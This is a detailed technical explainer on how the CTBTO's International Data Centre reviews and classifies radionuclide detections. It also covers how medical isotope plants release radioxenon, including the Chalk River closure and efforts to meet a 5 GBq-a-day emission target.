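Next, the analyst reviews the isotopes that the software found. For a particle filter, the analyst deletes false peaks, adds missed ones and decides which isotope best explains each peak. For xenon from the older SPALAX systems, the analyst can compare the software's fit with alternative calculations. A specimen report in *The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* (2001) has separate entries for peaks added or deleted and for isotopes added to or removed from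 the list, so a reader can see what the review changed.

Analysts often make corrections involving technetium-99m, a hospital tracer that is also on the IDC's list of treaty-relevant isotopes. It emits a gamma ray of 140.5 keV. Neutrons from cosmic radiation turn some of the detector's germanium into germanium-75m, which emits a gamma ray of 139.7 keV. When the peak is small, the software cannot tell the two isotopes apart by energy.

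*Enhancements to the CTBTO IDC radionuclide processing pipeline for particulate samples* (Gheddou, Kalinowski and Tomuta, 2017) describes a test that settles, in most cases, whether germanium explains a peak near 140 keV. Neutrons also create germanium-71m in the detector, which gives a peak at 198 keV about as large as the one from germanium-75m. If the peak near 140 keV is no larger than the one at 198 keV, germanium explains it. If it is much larger, some of it may come from technetium.

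The team tried several cutoffs for the ratio of the two peaks on about 5,000 spectra. A cutoff of 1.5 left only 28 spectra for analysts to examine, but it would have excluded real technetium peaks up to half the size of the germanium peak. A cutoff of 1.0 left 587. The team chose 1.1, which left 279. Even with this test, most of the flagged spectra were false alarms. Analysts confirmed technetium in only 22 of 597 spectra, 18 from one station in Argentina and four from one in Russia.

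Analysts cannot find a signal that the spectrum does not show. Kalinowski and colleagues describe a filter that a station counted for 24 hours without detecting a peak at 661.6 keV, the energy of caesium-137's gamma ray. A laboratory then found the peak by counting the filter for 72 hours.

### How often review changes the result

Gheddou and colleagues found about 33,500 false identifications, or 1.7 per sample, in the automatic results for 20,000 particle samples from 2014. About 8,000 were of cadmium-109 and 5,000 of technetium-99m. Analysts had to remove them all, and a backlog that began in the summer holidays lasted until the winter break.

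Many of these errors came from the choice of key line, the gamma energy the software uses to identify an isotope. For silver-106m it used 511.9 keV. Almost every spectrum has a peak there, because positrons and electrons give off 511 keV radiation when they annihilate each other. The IDC switched to silver-106m's line at 451 keV, where nothing natural interferes. This reduced false alarms but made the software less sensitive to silver-106m, because only 28 per cent of decays emit the 451 keV gamma ray, compared with 88 per cent for the 511.9 keV one.

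The IDC made several such changes between 2015 and 2017:

| Change to the software | Start | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New key lines for seven isotopes | January–June 2015 | 93% fewer false identifications of these isotopes |
| Automatic removal of false peaks | February 2015 | 40–50% fewer for analysts to remove |
| Technetium-99m test | July 2015 | 85% fewer false identifications of technetium-99m |
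| Subtraction of the detector's own radioactivity | November 2016 | Caesium-137 detections at Takasaki down from 9 to about 5 a month |

Overall, false identifications fell by about 70 per cent. The IDC also tracks how often the automatic level matches the level after analyst review, counting particle and xenon samples together. Agreement rose from about 40 per cent in 2014 to 80 per cent in 2017, above the target of 55 per cent.

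These figures are only a rough guide to the situation today because the IDC has since changed its xenon software twice. Agreement between the two reports also does not show that they are accurate, because an error that an analyst accepts will appear in both.

Software changes can also make it harder to follow trends. *Examining Nuisance Aerosol Detections* (2021), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, examined 18 years of particle detections and found a steep rise after 2016. The paper could not determine whether the air or the calculations had changed. The calculations may well be responsible, because the IDC introduced background subtraction in November 2016 and new baseline settings in January 2017. The paper concluded that the IDC should keep its methods stable so that analysts can recognize real changes in the atmosphere. Stable methods also matter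 for the levels, which depend on comparisons with a station's past results.

A program could also save analysts' time by picking out the filters that need attention. *Automatic Classification of Particulate Radionuclide Spectra* (2021) reports more than 94 per cent accuracy for a method that uses no knowledge of radioactivity. But most filters contain only natural radioactivity, so a program could score well while missing many of the filters that contain something else. To judge whether the method is safe to use, the IDC would need to know how many of its errors were missed detections.

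### Five levels for particle filters

The particle levels depend on the IDC's list of 84 relevant isotopes, which consists of fission products and of isotopes that form when neutrons from an explosion hit surrounding material.

| Level | What the filter contains |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Only natural radioactivity |
| 3 | One or more relevant isotopes, all in amounts usual for the station |
| 4 | A relevant isotope in an unusual amount |
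| 5 | Several relevant isotopes in unusual amounts, at least one of them a fission product |

Some European stations, for example, still detect caesium-137 from the Chernobyl accident. Their samples are Level 3 if the amount is typical for the station. The same amount would be Level 4 at a station that has never recorded caesium-137.

Only Level 5 automatically leads to a second measurement. According to the CTBTO, the sample goes to two of the network's 16 laboratories, whose more thorough analysis can take seven days. Each laboratory measures half of the filter. When Gheddou and colleagues reanalysed 13 samples from 2013 with the new background subtraction, their caesium-137 results closely matched the average of the two laboratories' results.

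Level 5 is best suited to explosions in the open air, because underground tests usually leak few particles. If a trace of a single isotope reached a station, the sample would be Level 4 at most, and only Level 3 if the station often detected that isotope.

States re-examine many of the flagged filters. The Belgian National Data Centre's *Summary of activities in 2023* reports that its staff reviewed 463 particle spectra with detections that the IDC had flagged. They considered most of the detections irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of an explosion in the rest. The staff reviewed 325 spectra in 2024, according to Gueibe and colleagues.

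In 2023 the Belgian team still had to look more closely at a few cases, such as a small amount of iodine-131 on the remote island of St Helena and traces of cerium-144 that several stations detected in March.

### Three levels for xenon

The IDC has sorted xenon samples into levels since August 2012. *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* (Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as two statistical tests in a row. The first determines whether any isotope's net count exceeds its decision threshold. If none does, the sample is Level A. The second compares the concentrations of the detected isotopes with those in earlier samples from the same station. The sample is Level B if all are within the usual range and Level C if at least one is above it.

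To define the usual range, the IDC needs a rule that works both for stations near isotope plants and for remote islands. A CTBTO poster by Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues (2017), *Updated Worldwide Background of CTBT-Relevant Xenon Isotopes*, gives this threshold for each isotope at each station:

threshold = median + 3(*Q*3 − *Q*1)

The software takes up to 365 days of past results. A quarter of them lie below *Q*1, half below the median and three quarters below *Q*3, so *Q*3 − *Q*1 is the spread of the middle half. One enormous plume barely affects these values, but it could raise an average considerably.

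Suppose a station's Xe-133 results have quartiles of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 mBq/m³. The threshold is

0.4 + 3(0.8 − 0.2) = 2.2 mBq/m³

A reading of 1.0 is well below this, so it is Level B, even though it is more than twice the median.

The IMS station on Easter Island, by contrast, may go a year or longer without detecting Xe-133. All three quartiles are then about zero, and so is the threshold. In practice, random variation in the counts would scatter the results slightly around zero. If the quartiles were −0.05, 0 and 0.05, the threshold would be 0.3. A reading of 1.0 is Level C with either threshold.

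### The 75th percentile

Some descriptions of the xenon levels give a simpler rule that sets the Level C threshold at *Q*3 alone, the 75th percentile of the station's recent results. In the example, the threshold would fall from 2.2 to 0.8 mBq/m³, and the reading of 1.0 would move from Level B to Level C.

The IDC's statistics make this version unlikely. If conditions stayed the same from year to year, about a quarter of new samples would exceed the 75th percentile of all past samples. If the IDC counted only samples containing xenon, just under half of the total, Level C would still make up about 12 per cent, but its actual share is 4 per cent. The simpler rule may have arisen because the formula contains *Q*3.

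The formula, on the other hand, can produce a share of this size. Xenon arrives in plumes, so most readings at a station are low and a few are very high. A lognormal distribution is a common model for such data, and with the quartiles from the example, about 5 per cent of its values exceed the threshold of 2.2 mBq/m³. If the readings followed a bell curve instead, the threshold would be about four standard deviations above the median, and only one reading in 40,000 would exceed it.

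More recent accounts agree with the general principle but omit the formula. Liu and colleagues mention a threshold calculated from earlier samples over a period "such as 365 days". Sarathi, Eslinger and colleagues (2025), in *Noble Gas Anomaly Detection Methods Considering Civilian Backgrounds*, also describe the current scheme as a comparison with the station's own history. So the 2017 formula is probably still in use, although the IDC may have adjusted it since.

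### Six years of results

Between September 2012 and August 2018, IDC analysts reviewed more than 80,000 xenon spectra from 25 certified systems. Gheddou and Kalinowski, in *Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data*, report how they sorted them:

| Level | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| A: no radioxenon detected | 52% |
| B: usual for the station | 43% |
| C: unusual for the station | 4% |
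| No level assigned | 1% |

The 4 per cent at Level C come to about 3,200 samples, or three every two days. Ely and colleagues suggest that a review team might be able to examine five to ten radionuclide events a day in detail. Such a team could manage Level C alone, but adding Level B would bring the total to about 17 xenon samples a day, not counting particle filters.

Some regions differ widely from the global average. In the slightly earlier count by Gheddou and colleagues, which covers more than 50,000 spectra up to May 2017, Level C made up 0 to 15 per cent of samples, depending on the region. Stations in Cameroon, Tahiti and Panama had a clean background. Those downwind of isotope plants, such as Charlottesville in Virginia, Stockholm and Darwin, detected xenon much more often and at higher concentrations.

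Each North Korean test accounts for at most a handful of the 3,200 samples, so for the purpose of finding tests, nearly every Level C result was a false positive. The IDC uses Level C only to flag samples that deserve a closer look, and states then narrow the selection further. In 2023 the Belgian National Data Centre picked out six xenon samples from the whole network, all most likely from civilian sources. At the earlier rate, the IDC would have put more than 500 samples in Level C that year.

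### When xenon from a test looks ordinary

The opposite error, a false negative, is harder to count because nobody knows how many leaks the network has missed. But xenon from a test can fall within a station's usual range. Gheddou and Kalinowski warn that concentrations from nuclear explosions may be similar to those from isotope plants, or lower.

After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the radioactive xenon readings at Yellowknife in Canada added up to only about 2.1 mBq/m³ over five days, and part of that was probably background. The station has recorded much higher values from lawful sources, so these samples would not have stood out by concentration alone. Analysts needed the weather model to link them to the test.

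North Korea's test of 12 February 2013 shows that the level assigned to a sample depends heavily on the size of the leak. About eight weeks after the test, the station at Takasaki in Japan detected both Xe-133 and Xe-131m. Liu and colleagues list three of the samples as Level C. The ratio of the two isotopes was within the range Takasaki normally records, but both concentrations were unusually high for the station.

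If the leak had been ten times weaker, the highest Xe-133 reading would have been about 0.3 mBq/m³, around the 85th percentile of Takasaki's results, and the formula would probably have classified the sample as Level B. The highest Xe-131m reading, about 0.06 mBq/m³, might have been too low to detect. Analysts would have had no reason to look more closely based on the xenon level, even though the explosion was the same.

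Takasaki recorded 0.3 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 on 21–22 February, nine days after the test. This could have been a late leak, but it looked no different from a reactor release, and there was too little evidence to link it to the explosion.

A Level B sample is not necessarily harmless because, as Ely and colleagues point out, a normal concentration does not identify the source. The IDC therefore also checks the isotope ratios of Level B samples and adds a flag to its report if a ratio is above a set limit.

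### A baseline that adapts to pollution

The xenon threshold depends on the past year's samples, so it rises when xenon from a new plant begins to reach a station. Suppose a station has detected no xenon for a year, and every sample without xenon counts as zero. A new plant then starts up, and its xenon appears in 40 per cent of the samples, always at 1 mBq/m³.

At first, the quartiles and the threshold are all zero, and every plume is Level C. This continues until more than a quarter of the past year's samples contain xenon, which takes about 228 days. *Q*3 then jumps to 1, while *Q*1 and the median are still zero, so the threshold becomes

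0 + 3(1 − 0) = 3 mBq/m³

From then on, the plant's plumes are classified as Level B. A leak from a nuclear test that reaches the station at 2.5 mBq/m³ is also classified as Level B, although it would have been Level C eight months earlier.

The threshold also takes time to come down. If the plant closes after several years, the threshold remains at 3 mBq/m³ for another 137 days, even though the air is clean, because more than a quarter of the past year's samples still contain the plant's xenon. A similar delay may have occurred at stations in eastern North America after the Chalk River plant stopped production in late 2016. IDC reports also include statistics for the past 30 days, which reflect such changes sooner.

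If the plant's xenon reached the station in only 20 per cent of the samples, *Q*3 would stay at zero. Every plume would then be Level C, even if analysts knew where it came from. Ely and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. Isotope plants often release xenon in bursts, and the wind carries only some of these to a given station, so high readings may be normal there and still look like isolated events.

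A leak from elsewhere may be impossible to notice close to a large plant. The CTBTO operated a mobile xenon system in Jakarta, near an Indonesian isotope plant, from December 2012 to August 2013. Gheddou and colleagues report that the system often detected all four isotopes and recorded concentrations of up to 10,000 mBq/m³. Small releases from another source were difficult to detect against this background.

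### Caesium after Fukushima

The particle levels adapt in a similar way. The IDC uses an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent samples more weight than old ones. In its basic form, each new result *x* changes the baseline *b* to

*b*new = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*b*old

A larger *α* makes the baseline adapt faster. With *α* = 0.1, for example, if a station had never detected an isotope and then measured the same amount in every sample, its baseline would reach 52 per cent of that amount after seven samples and 90 per cent after 22. PNNL says the method is meant to decide when a station detects a man-made isotope so often that it is no longer interesting.

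After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the baseline adapted to the fallout while it was still in the air, so the scheme classified most of that year's caesium-137 detections as usual. Before the accident, the network detected caesium-137 on about 300 filters a year. In 2011 it detected it on 2,278 of roughly 20,000 filters. The scheme classified 689 of these detections as unusual (Level 4 or 5) and 1,589 as usual (Level 3). Even if 300 of the Level 3 detections would have occurred anyway, the accident probably caused the other nearly 1,300.

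This adjustment spared analysts from treating every filter as a new discovery when they already knew the source. But it also meant that the scheme could have classed caesium-137 from a nuclear test that spring as usual at many stations. Even with the adjustment, analysts still had thousands of unusual detections across all isotopes to investigate in 2011, most of them from the same accident.

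## How medical isotope plants release xenon, and how they can release less

Most of the radioxenon that IMS stations detect comes from a few plants that make molybdenum-99 for hospitals. There were 13 such plants in 2017. Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which doctors use in about 40 million diagnostic procedures a year, roughly 80 per cent of all nuclear medicine, according to Brown (2026), in *3rd International Workshop on Medical Radioisotopes Supply*. Hospitals cannot stockpile either isotope because technetium-99m loses half its activity in six hours and molybdenum-99 in 66 hours. The plants therefore have to make more molybdenum-99 every week, and each batch creates more xenon.

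### From uranium to molybdenum-99

Production begins in a research reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium in small metal targets. About 6 per cent of the fissions produce molybdenum-99. It decays even as it forms, so the amount levels off. After *t* hours in the reactor, it has reached this share of its maximum:

1 − (1/2)^(*t*/66)

Matthews, Achim and colleagues (2011), in *WOSMIP II*, describe the process at the Institute for Radioelements (IRE) in Fleurus, Belgium, one of the largest producers. Targets there spend about 150 hours in a reactor, which gives 79 per cent of the maximum. Another 150 hours would raise this only to 96 per cent. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon*, give five to seven days as the typical irradiation time.

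IRE lets the targets cool for about 30 hours and then dissolves them to extract the molybdenum. Some plants use acid for this and others use an alkaline solution. The solid metal holds the xenon in place, and dissolving it frees the gas all at once. A typical IRE batch contains about 9,000 curies (3.3 × 10¹⁴ Bq) of molybdenum-99 and the same activity of Xe-133.

A plant could release less Xe-133 by waiting longer before dissolving the targets, but molybdenum-99 decays about twice as fast as Xe-133. After an extra 5.2 days, half of the xenon would be left but only 27 per cent of the molybdenum. Producers therefore work as quickly as they can, and the xenon has little time to decay before it comes out.

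Xenon continues to escape later in the process because the solution and the waste contain radioactive iodine, which keeps decaying into xenon for days or weeks. Hoffman and Berg mention that plants also release xenon when they set their radioactive waste in cement.

Plants have two main ways of holding the gas back. The Australian producer ANSTO, at Lucas Heights near Sydney, draws it into evacuated tanks and keeps it there for about five weeks. Other plants pass the gas through charcoal, which holds xenon back much as the adsorbent in an IMS sampler does. Either method gives the xenon time to decay before the remainder is released through the chimney. Holding the gas for five weeks cuts the Xe-133 release about 100-fold, and six weeks cuts it about 260-fold. Xe-131m decays more slowly, so six weeks reduces it only about 12-fold.

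### Why power reactors release less

A power reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat splits roughly 10²⁰ nuclei a second. Nearly 7 per cent of these fissions lead to Xe-133, so the fuel soon contains about 6 × 10¹⁸ Bq of it, some 19,000 times as much as an IRE batch. But the fuel stays in sealed metal rods for more than a year, and most of the xenon decays inside them. The reactor releases only xenon that leaks from the rods or forms from traces of uranium outside them.

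On average, a power reactor releases about 10⁹ Bq of Xe-133 a day, or one six-billionth of what it contains. Isotope plants release between 10⁹ and 10¹³ Bq a day. In his slides *Emissions from Fission-Based Medical Isotope Production*, Bowyer (2014) of PNNL attributes this 10,000-fold range to how much molybdenum a plant makes, whether it uses acid or alkali, how it traps the gas, and how well it is run. A leaky valve or a worn seal can greatly increase releases.

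Belgium has both kinds of source. Matthews and colleagues give annual releases for each, from which the daily averages follow:

| Source | Xe-133 per year (Bq) | Daily average (Bq) |
|---|---|---|
| IRE isotope plant | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| Tihange power station, three reactors | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| SCK CEN nuclear research centre | 5.7 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Doel power station, four reactors | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 7.8 × 10⁷ |

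The isotope plant accounted for more than 98 per cent of the total. Its figure is a calculation for a typical year around 2009, while the others come from measurements or the operators' reports. Tihange released about 500 times as much as Doel because the two stations treat their waste gas differently. The usual figure of 10⁹ Bq a day can therefore be far off for a particular reactor.

A typical isotope plant releases about as much radioxenon as all the world's nuclear power plants combined, according to *Influence of Small-Scale Radioxenon Sources* (Schoeppner, Kalinowski and Kusmierczyk-Michulec, 2017). *Source Term Analysis of Xenon* (Auer, 2021) estimates that the major isotope plants together release about ten times as much as the power plants. Both estimates are rough because few isotope plants published how much they released.

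A one-kiloton nuclear explosion creates about 10¹⁶ Bq of Xe-133. If 0.1 per cent leaked out after three days, the release would be about 10¹³ Bq, as much as the highest-emitting isotope plant released in a day. Estimated releases from past underground explosions range from less than 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ Bq. Bowyer expects most underground tests to release less than 10¹² Bq. If so, a day's operation at IRE in 2009 released more xenon than most underground tests would.

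### How often stations detect it

The 2014 figure of 32.4 per cent of samples with Xe-133 is an average over very different stations. The CTBTO (2013) reported up to 400 detections a year at one station and only one at others. Its staff also estimated how strongly isotope plants affected each existing xenon station, and by 2011 they rated the effect as significant at 11 of them.

Takasaki in Japan detected Xe-133 in 531 samples between 2020 and 2022, about a quarter of the total. Four-fifths of these detections came in runs of two or more samples. Plumes can take days to pass, and several sources may contribute to one run, so there are far more detections than separate releases.

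Isotope production can affect the particle filters too. In the years before 2011, the IMS station in Buenos Aires detected iodine-131 or technetium-99m on 20 to 50 filters a year, mostly when the wind came from the south. Argentina makes molybdenum-99 at Ezeiza, outside the city. Matthews and colleagues list the plant as a possible source, along with clinics near the station that use the same isotopes.

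### The closure of Chalk River

When Canada stopped making molybdenum-99 at Chalk River, monitoring stations could measure the xenon background without its largest source. The plant had supplied about 40 per cent of the world's molybdenum-99 and released around 10¹³ Bq of Xe-133 a day.

The clearest result comes from Charlottesville in Virginia, roughly 1,000 km to the south. The station detected Xe-133 in 1,237 samples (56 per cent) over three years when the plant was operating, and in 247 (11 per cent) in 2020–2022, after it had stopped. Runs of consecutive detections also became shorter. While the plant was operating, 80 per cent of detections fell in runs of up to 17 samples, or 8.5 days at 12 hours per sample. Afterwards, the same share fell in runs of up to 7 samples, or 3.5 days.

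If nothing else changed between the two periods, Chalk River caused about four out of five detections at Charlottesville. Other things may have changed, but a drop this large is hard to explain without the plant. The IDC also saw a decline at St. John's in Newfoundland, another station that is often downwind. The remaining detections at Charlottesville may have come from nuclear power stations rather than isotope plants, since nine power stations operate within 350 km.

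An earlier interruption in Europe had a similar effect. When the European isotope plants stopped and Chalk River kept running, Xe-133 levels fell about tenfold in Paris but hardly changed at other European stations.

Hoffman and Berg's findings for the world as a whole were less encouraging. They compared station data from the Chalk River reactor's normal operation with data from when it was off and when it was running but no longer making isotopes. Across all stations combined, the median Xe-133 concentration barely changed when isotope production stopped. They suggest that other producers made up for the lost output and so released more xenon. During the complete shutdowns, the European stations recorded more Xe-133, and IRE's emissions were about 10 per cent higher in a month without Canadian production than in a month with it.

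Their evidence for a shift to other regions is weak. The IRE comparison covers only two months, which could differ by 10 per cent for many reasons. The period after isotope production ended is short, from the end of October 2016 to mid-February 2017, and includes no summer. A median can also hide the effect of a large plant. If most samples contain little or no xenon both before and after the closure, the median barely changes, even if the large plumes have gone. The drop at Charlottesville is better evidence of how a closure affects nearby stations, but it cannot show what happened near the plants that took over production.

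The reactor also released xenon, roughly 1 to 5 per cent of the site's emissions according to Hoffman and Berg. If the whole site released 10¹³ Bq a day, the reactor's share would be 1–5 × 10¹¹ Bq a day, as much as 100 to 500 average power reactors release. After isotope production ended, a station in nearby Ottawa found Xe-135 more often and in larger amounts than before.

Sources give two dates for the closure of Canada's NRU reactor. The plant stopped making molybdenum-99 on 31 October 2016, but the government kept the reactor on standby in case of a shortage. Operators shut it down for good on 31 March 2018, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Canada's NRU reactor permanently shut down* (2018) and World Nuclear News' *Canadian isotope reactor enters retirement*. Some papers on the xenon background mistakenly give the 2018 date for the end of isotope production.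 The 2016 date matters most for the monitoring stations because at least 95 per cent of the emissions ended then.

### Who makes molybdenum-99 now

Reactors in Europe, South Africa, Australia and Russia met demand after Chalk River stopped. At an OECD workshop in Paris in April 2026, Brown heard that six reactors had until recently produced almost all of the world's molybdenum-99. Most talks on the subject were about new facilities, some meant to replace old reactors that will soon close.

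The table lists the main established plants outside Russia and three newer projects. The shares date from about 2009 to 2011, before Chalk River closed, so they indicate relative size only.

| Plant | Size or status | Known steps on xenon |
|---|---|---|
| Petten, Netherlands | 26% of world supply | Very low reported releases |
| IRE, Fleurus, Belgium | 16% | Trap for xenon under development; chimney monitor |
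| NTP, Pelindaba, South Africa | 16% | – |
| ANSTO, Lucas Heights, Australia | 9% | Storage tanks; chimney monitor |
| Ezeiza, Argentina | 5% | – |
| Serpong, Indonesia | Small, with customers in Asia | Pledge to cut releases; chimney monitor |
| KAERI, South Korea | Planned | Pledge to cut releases |
| SHINE, Wisconsin | Planned | Chimney monitor planned |
| Niowave, Michigan | Pilot plant | Chimney monitor |

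South Korea's plans worry monitors because of the plant's location. Bowyer simulated releases of 10¹² Bq a day from a Korean reactor site and found that they would often reach Takasaki, the station that detected xenon from North Korea's 2013 test. The Korean institute KAERI, which was planning the plant, had agreed to work on keeping its releases well below that rate.

Some new methods make molybdenum-99 without splitting uranium, so they produce no xenon. A reactor can add a neutron to molybdenum-98, or an accelerator can knock a neutron out of molybdenum-100. If these methods replaced uranium fission, the largest source of background xenon would disappear.

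Methods that use fusion or an accelerator can still produce xenon. SHINE uses an accelerator to fuse hydrogen isotopes, which provides neutrons to split uranium in a liquid. For a pilot plant that would meet about 4 per cent of world demand, the company expected each batch to contain about 2 × 10¹⁴ Bq of Xe-133 and almost as much Xe-135 before any trapping. The full-size plant would meet about a quarter of world demand and produce six times as much xenon. SHINE originally planned to operate at that scale from 2015.

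Nuclear medicine is growing quickly, but its xenon releases may grow more slowly. Brown reports expected growth of around 30 per cent a year in isotopes for treating cancer, such as lutetium-177. Producers generally make lutetium-177 by irradiating ytterbium or lutetium, which involves no uranium fission. Molybdenum-99 production grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018.

### The target of 5 GBq a day

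Moving the affected stations would not solve the problem. Matthews and colleagues describe a hypothetical isotope plant at Lynchburg, less than 100 km upwind of the Charlottesville station. Its xenon would probably exceed what the detector can handle, leaving the station unable to detect xenon from a nuclear test. No nearby site would be good either, because low-pressure systems cross the eastern United States every three to five days and would spread the gas over the whole region. The CTBTO's member states would also have to approve the move.

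Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues (2013), in *Maximum Reasonable Radioxenon Releases from Medical Isotope Production Facilities*, looked for a maximum daily release that would have little effect on the monitoring stations and that a large producer could achieve in practice. They used weather models to estimate xenon concentrations around the world for plants releasing different amounts. In most places, the network would begin to detect a plant when it released somewhere between 1 and 10 GBq (10⁹ to 10¹⁰ Bq) a day. They settled on 5 GBq a day.

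A rough calculation shows why the answer lies in this range. A release of 5 GBq a day is about 58,000 Bq a second. Suppose that far downwind the plume is 200 km wide and 1 km deep, and the wind blows at 5 metres a second. The xenon then mixes into 10⁹ cubic metres of air every second, which gives

58,000 / 10⁹ Bq/m³ ≈ 0.06 mBq/m³

At a distant station, xenon from a plant that releases the target of 5 GBq a day would be below the roughly 0.2 mBq/m³ that IMS systems can detect. A release of 10¹³ Bq a day would produce more than 100 mBq/m³ there. Closer to the plant, where the plume might be only 20 km wide, even 5 GBq a day would produce about 0.6 mBq/m³, so meeting the target would not prevent detections at a nearby station.

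Chalk River released 10¹³ Bq a day, about 2,000 times the target, and IRE averaged about 700 times the target in 2009. If all 13 plants working in 2017 had met the target, they would together have released at most 65 GBq a day. The world's 450 or so power reactors, at 1 GBq a day each, would then have released about seven times as much as the isotope plants. The remaining background would have come mostly from many weak sources instead of a few strong ones.

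Petten seems to have met the emission target before it was set. Matthews and colleagues report that the plant released only 20 curies of Xe-133 a year, out of the 680,000 it handled. That is about 2 GBq a day from a plant with a quarter of the world market. Its staff dissolve the irradiated targets in an alkaline solution, turn the resulting hydrogen into water with hot copper oxide, and let the heavy xenon sink to the bottom of a tall tube, where they can separate it from the lighter gas. If the figure is right, a large producer can meet the emission target, at least one that can design its process around it.

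### Trapping the gas

Older plants have to add equipment to buildings that nobody designed for it. The holding time that a plant needs depends on how far it has to reduce its emissions. Since Xe-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, the time for a reduction by a factor of *F* is

*t* = 5.24 × log₂ *F* days

A 700-fold reduction would have taken about 50 days for IRE in 2009 and about 57 for Chalk River. Each additional five days or so halves the release again, so going from a moderate reduction to a very large one takes little extra time.

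Matthews and colleagues describe a system that the Belgian research centre SCK CEN proposed for IRE:

1. A tank collects contaminated gas from each step of the process.
2. Filters remove water, carbon dioxide and iodine, which would otherwise take up space on the charcoal.
3. The gas flows at 10 litres a minute through a column of charcoal at about −78 °C. Xenon sticks better at low temperatures, so the column can be smaller.

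The column would hold xenon for about 45 days and reduce Xe-133 up to 400-fold, close to the reduction from decay alone over that time. Based on the 2009 figures, IRE would still have released about 9 GBq a day, almost twice the later target.

Some gas never reaches the trap. If a thousandth of the gas leaks out, even a perfect trap cannot reduce the total release by more than a factor of 1,000. ANSTO found that its plastic hoses failed, that gas escaped when workers disconnected equipment, and that its tanks sometimes lost their vacuum. It fitted steel-braided hoses, spring-loaded valves and a second buffer tank. For a plant that needs to cut its releases several hundredfold, these ordinary repairs may matter as much as the charcoal.

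SCK CEN then developed a smaller trap with a new material, under a CTBTO contract and with European Union funding. The trap worked in the laboratory, and industrial tests at IRE were due to start in June 2015, according to the CTBTO's *Mitigating Effects of Xenon Emissions* (2015). The developers hoped other producers could use the same system.

Researchers have also considered labelling the gas instead of trapping it. If a plant irradiated one gram of ordinary xenon along with its uranium, the gas would contain isotopes that fission hardly produces, such as Xe-127, the tracer in the Nevada experiment. Measurements at monitoring stations could then show that the gas came from a plant. However, the plant would release more radioactivity, which regulators and neighbours might not welcome.

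### What producers think

No health rule requires producers to cut their xenon releases to 5 GBq a day. Matthews and colleagues calculated that the highest average concentration around the Belgian plants was 96.6 Bq/m³, which would give a person living there all year a dose of 4.2 microsieverts. Most people receive more than 2,000 microsieverts a year from natural radiation. But that concentration is nearly 500,000 times the minimum an IMS station can detect, so releases that are safe for a plant's neighbours can still interfere with monitoring.

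Emmy Hoffmann of ANSTO told a 2015 workshop in Brussels that producers exist to supply medicine and, apart from the effect on the IMS, had no reason to reduce their emissions further. They also have little room to raise prices. Brown describes molybdenum-99 as practically a commodity, whose widespread use depends on its price. Supply is also fragile. In 2011 more than half of the reactors that irradiated the targets were over 40 years old, and breakdowns had already caused shortages. A plant that stopped production to install a trap could leave hospitals without tests for heart disease and cancer.

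Not every producer considers the cost a serious obstacle. Yudiutomo Imardjoko, who ran the Indonesian company PT INUKI, said in Brussels that three years of work on emissions had not been very expensive. His plant was much smaller than IRE's, so its costs may be a poor guide to those of a large plant.

Producers and monitors discuss these problems at the Workshop on Signatures of Medical and Industrial Isotope Production (WOSMIP), which PNNL helped start in 2009. At the second meeting, in 2011, some participants proposed a voluntary limit on emissions. Others objected that if one plant proved it could meet the limit, regulators might make it compulsory for all.

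By 2013 attitudes had changed, and IRE signed a pledge to work with the CTBTO on reducing the effects of its xenon. ANSTO, PT INUKI, KAERI and the American companies Coquí RadioPharmaceuticals and NorthStar Medical Radioisotopes had also signed by the time of the 2015 workshop. By the end of the workshop, there were ten signatories.

These pledges were less substantial than they might seem, because only three of the first six signatories (IRE, ANSTO and PT INUKI) were then making molybdenum-99 from uranium. The South Korean plant did not exist yet, and no American company was producing the isotope by fission. But a pledge can matter more when a company is still designing its plant, because it is easier to include a trap from the start than to add one later.

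The signatories agreed to cooperate, to reduce emissions or to share data, but not all of them promised to reach 5 GBq a day. The CTBTO's *WOSMIP V* (2015) reports that several producers intended to work towards the target and that one major producer was already meeting it. Workshop participants agreed that trapping the xenon would be ideal, but that sharing measurements from the chimneys would also help.

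### Measuring what leaves the chimney

A plant that cannot stop its releases can still tell nuclear test monitors when they happen and how large they are. Traditional chimney detectors were of little use for this because they only had to show that a plant was within its safety limits. IRE's old system counted all the radioxenon together without distinguishing the isotopes, and xenon set off false alarms in its iodine detector. At Chalk River, the standard detector sorted its counts into only four broad energy ranges.

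PNNL's project Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX) instead installs germanium detectors in the chimneys to measure each isotope separately. The first went to IRE and the second to ANSTO in October 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The detectors send their results to a confidential central database. Confidentiality probably matters to producers because the timing of the releases reveals when they process each batch.

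NNSA, the US agency that funds much of this work, later reported a monitor at Niowave and plans for another at SHINE. The project has also expanded to the power industry. *Radioxenon emissions from nuclear power plants and medical isotope production facilities*, by Friese, Petts and colleagues, presents data from one isotope plant and two power stations. *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)*, by Metz, Doll and colleagues (2025), reports that by September 2025 STAX was in its seventh year and sharing data with national data centres.

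Where no such data exist, analysts often have only an estimate of a plant's annual total. Friese, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*, point out that analysts then usually assume a constant release. But plants work in batches. If a plant releases 7 × 10¹² Bq a week in two 12-hour bursts, the average is 10¹² Bq a day, but the rate during a burst is seven times that, and no xenon comes out for the other six days. An analyst who assumed the average would expect xenon on days when there was none and underestimate the size of the plumes from the bursts.

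Even rough inventories are useful for estimating the background over a year. Gueibe, Kalinowski and colleagues (2017), in *Setting the baseline for estimated background observations at IMS systems*, collected published emissions for isotope plants and power stations and used a weather model to predict the concentrations at each IMS station. For most stations, the Xe-133 predictions were of the same order of magnitude as the measurements. However, an analyst who has to explain a single sample needs to know what a plant released on particular days.

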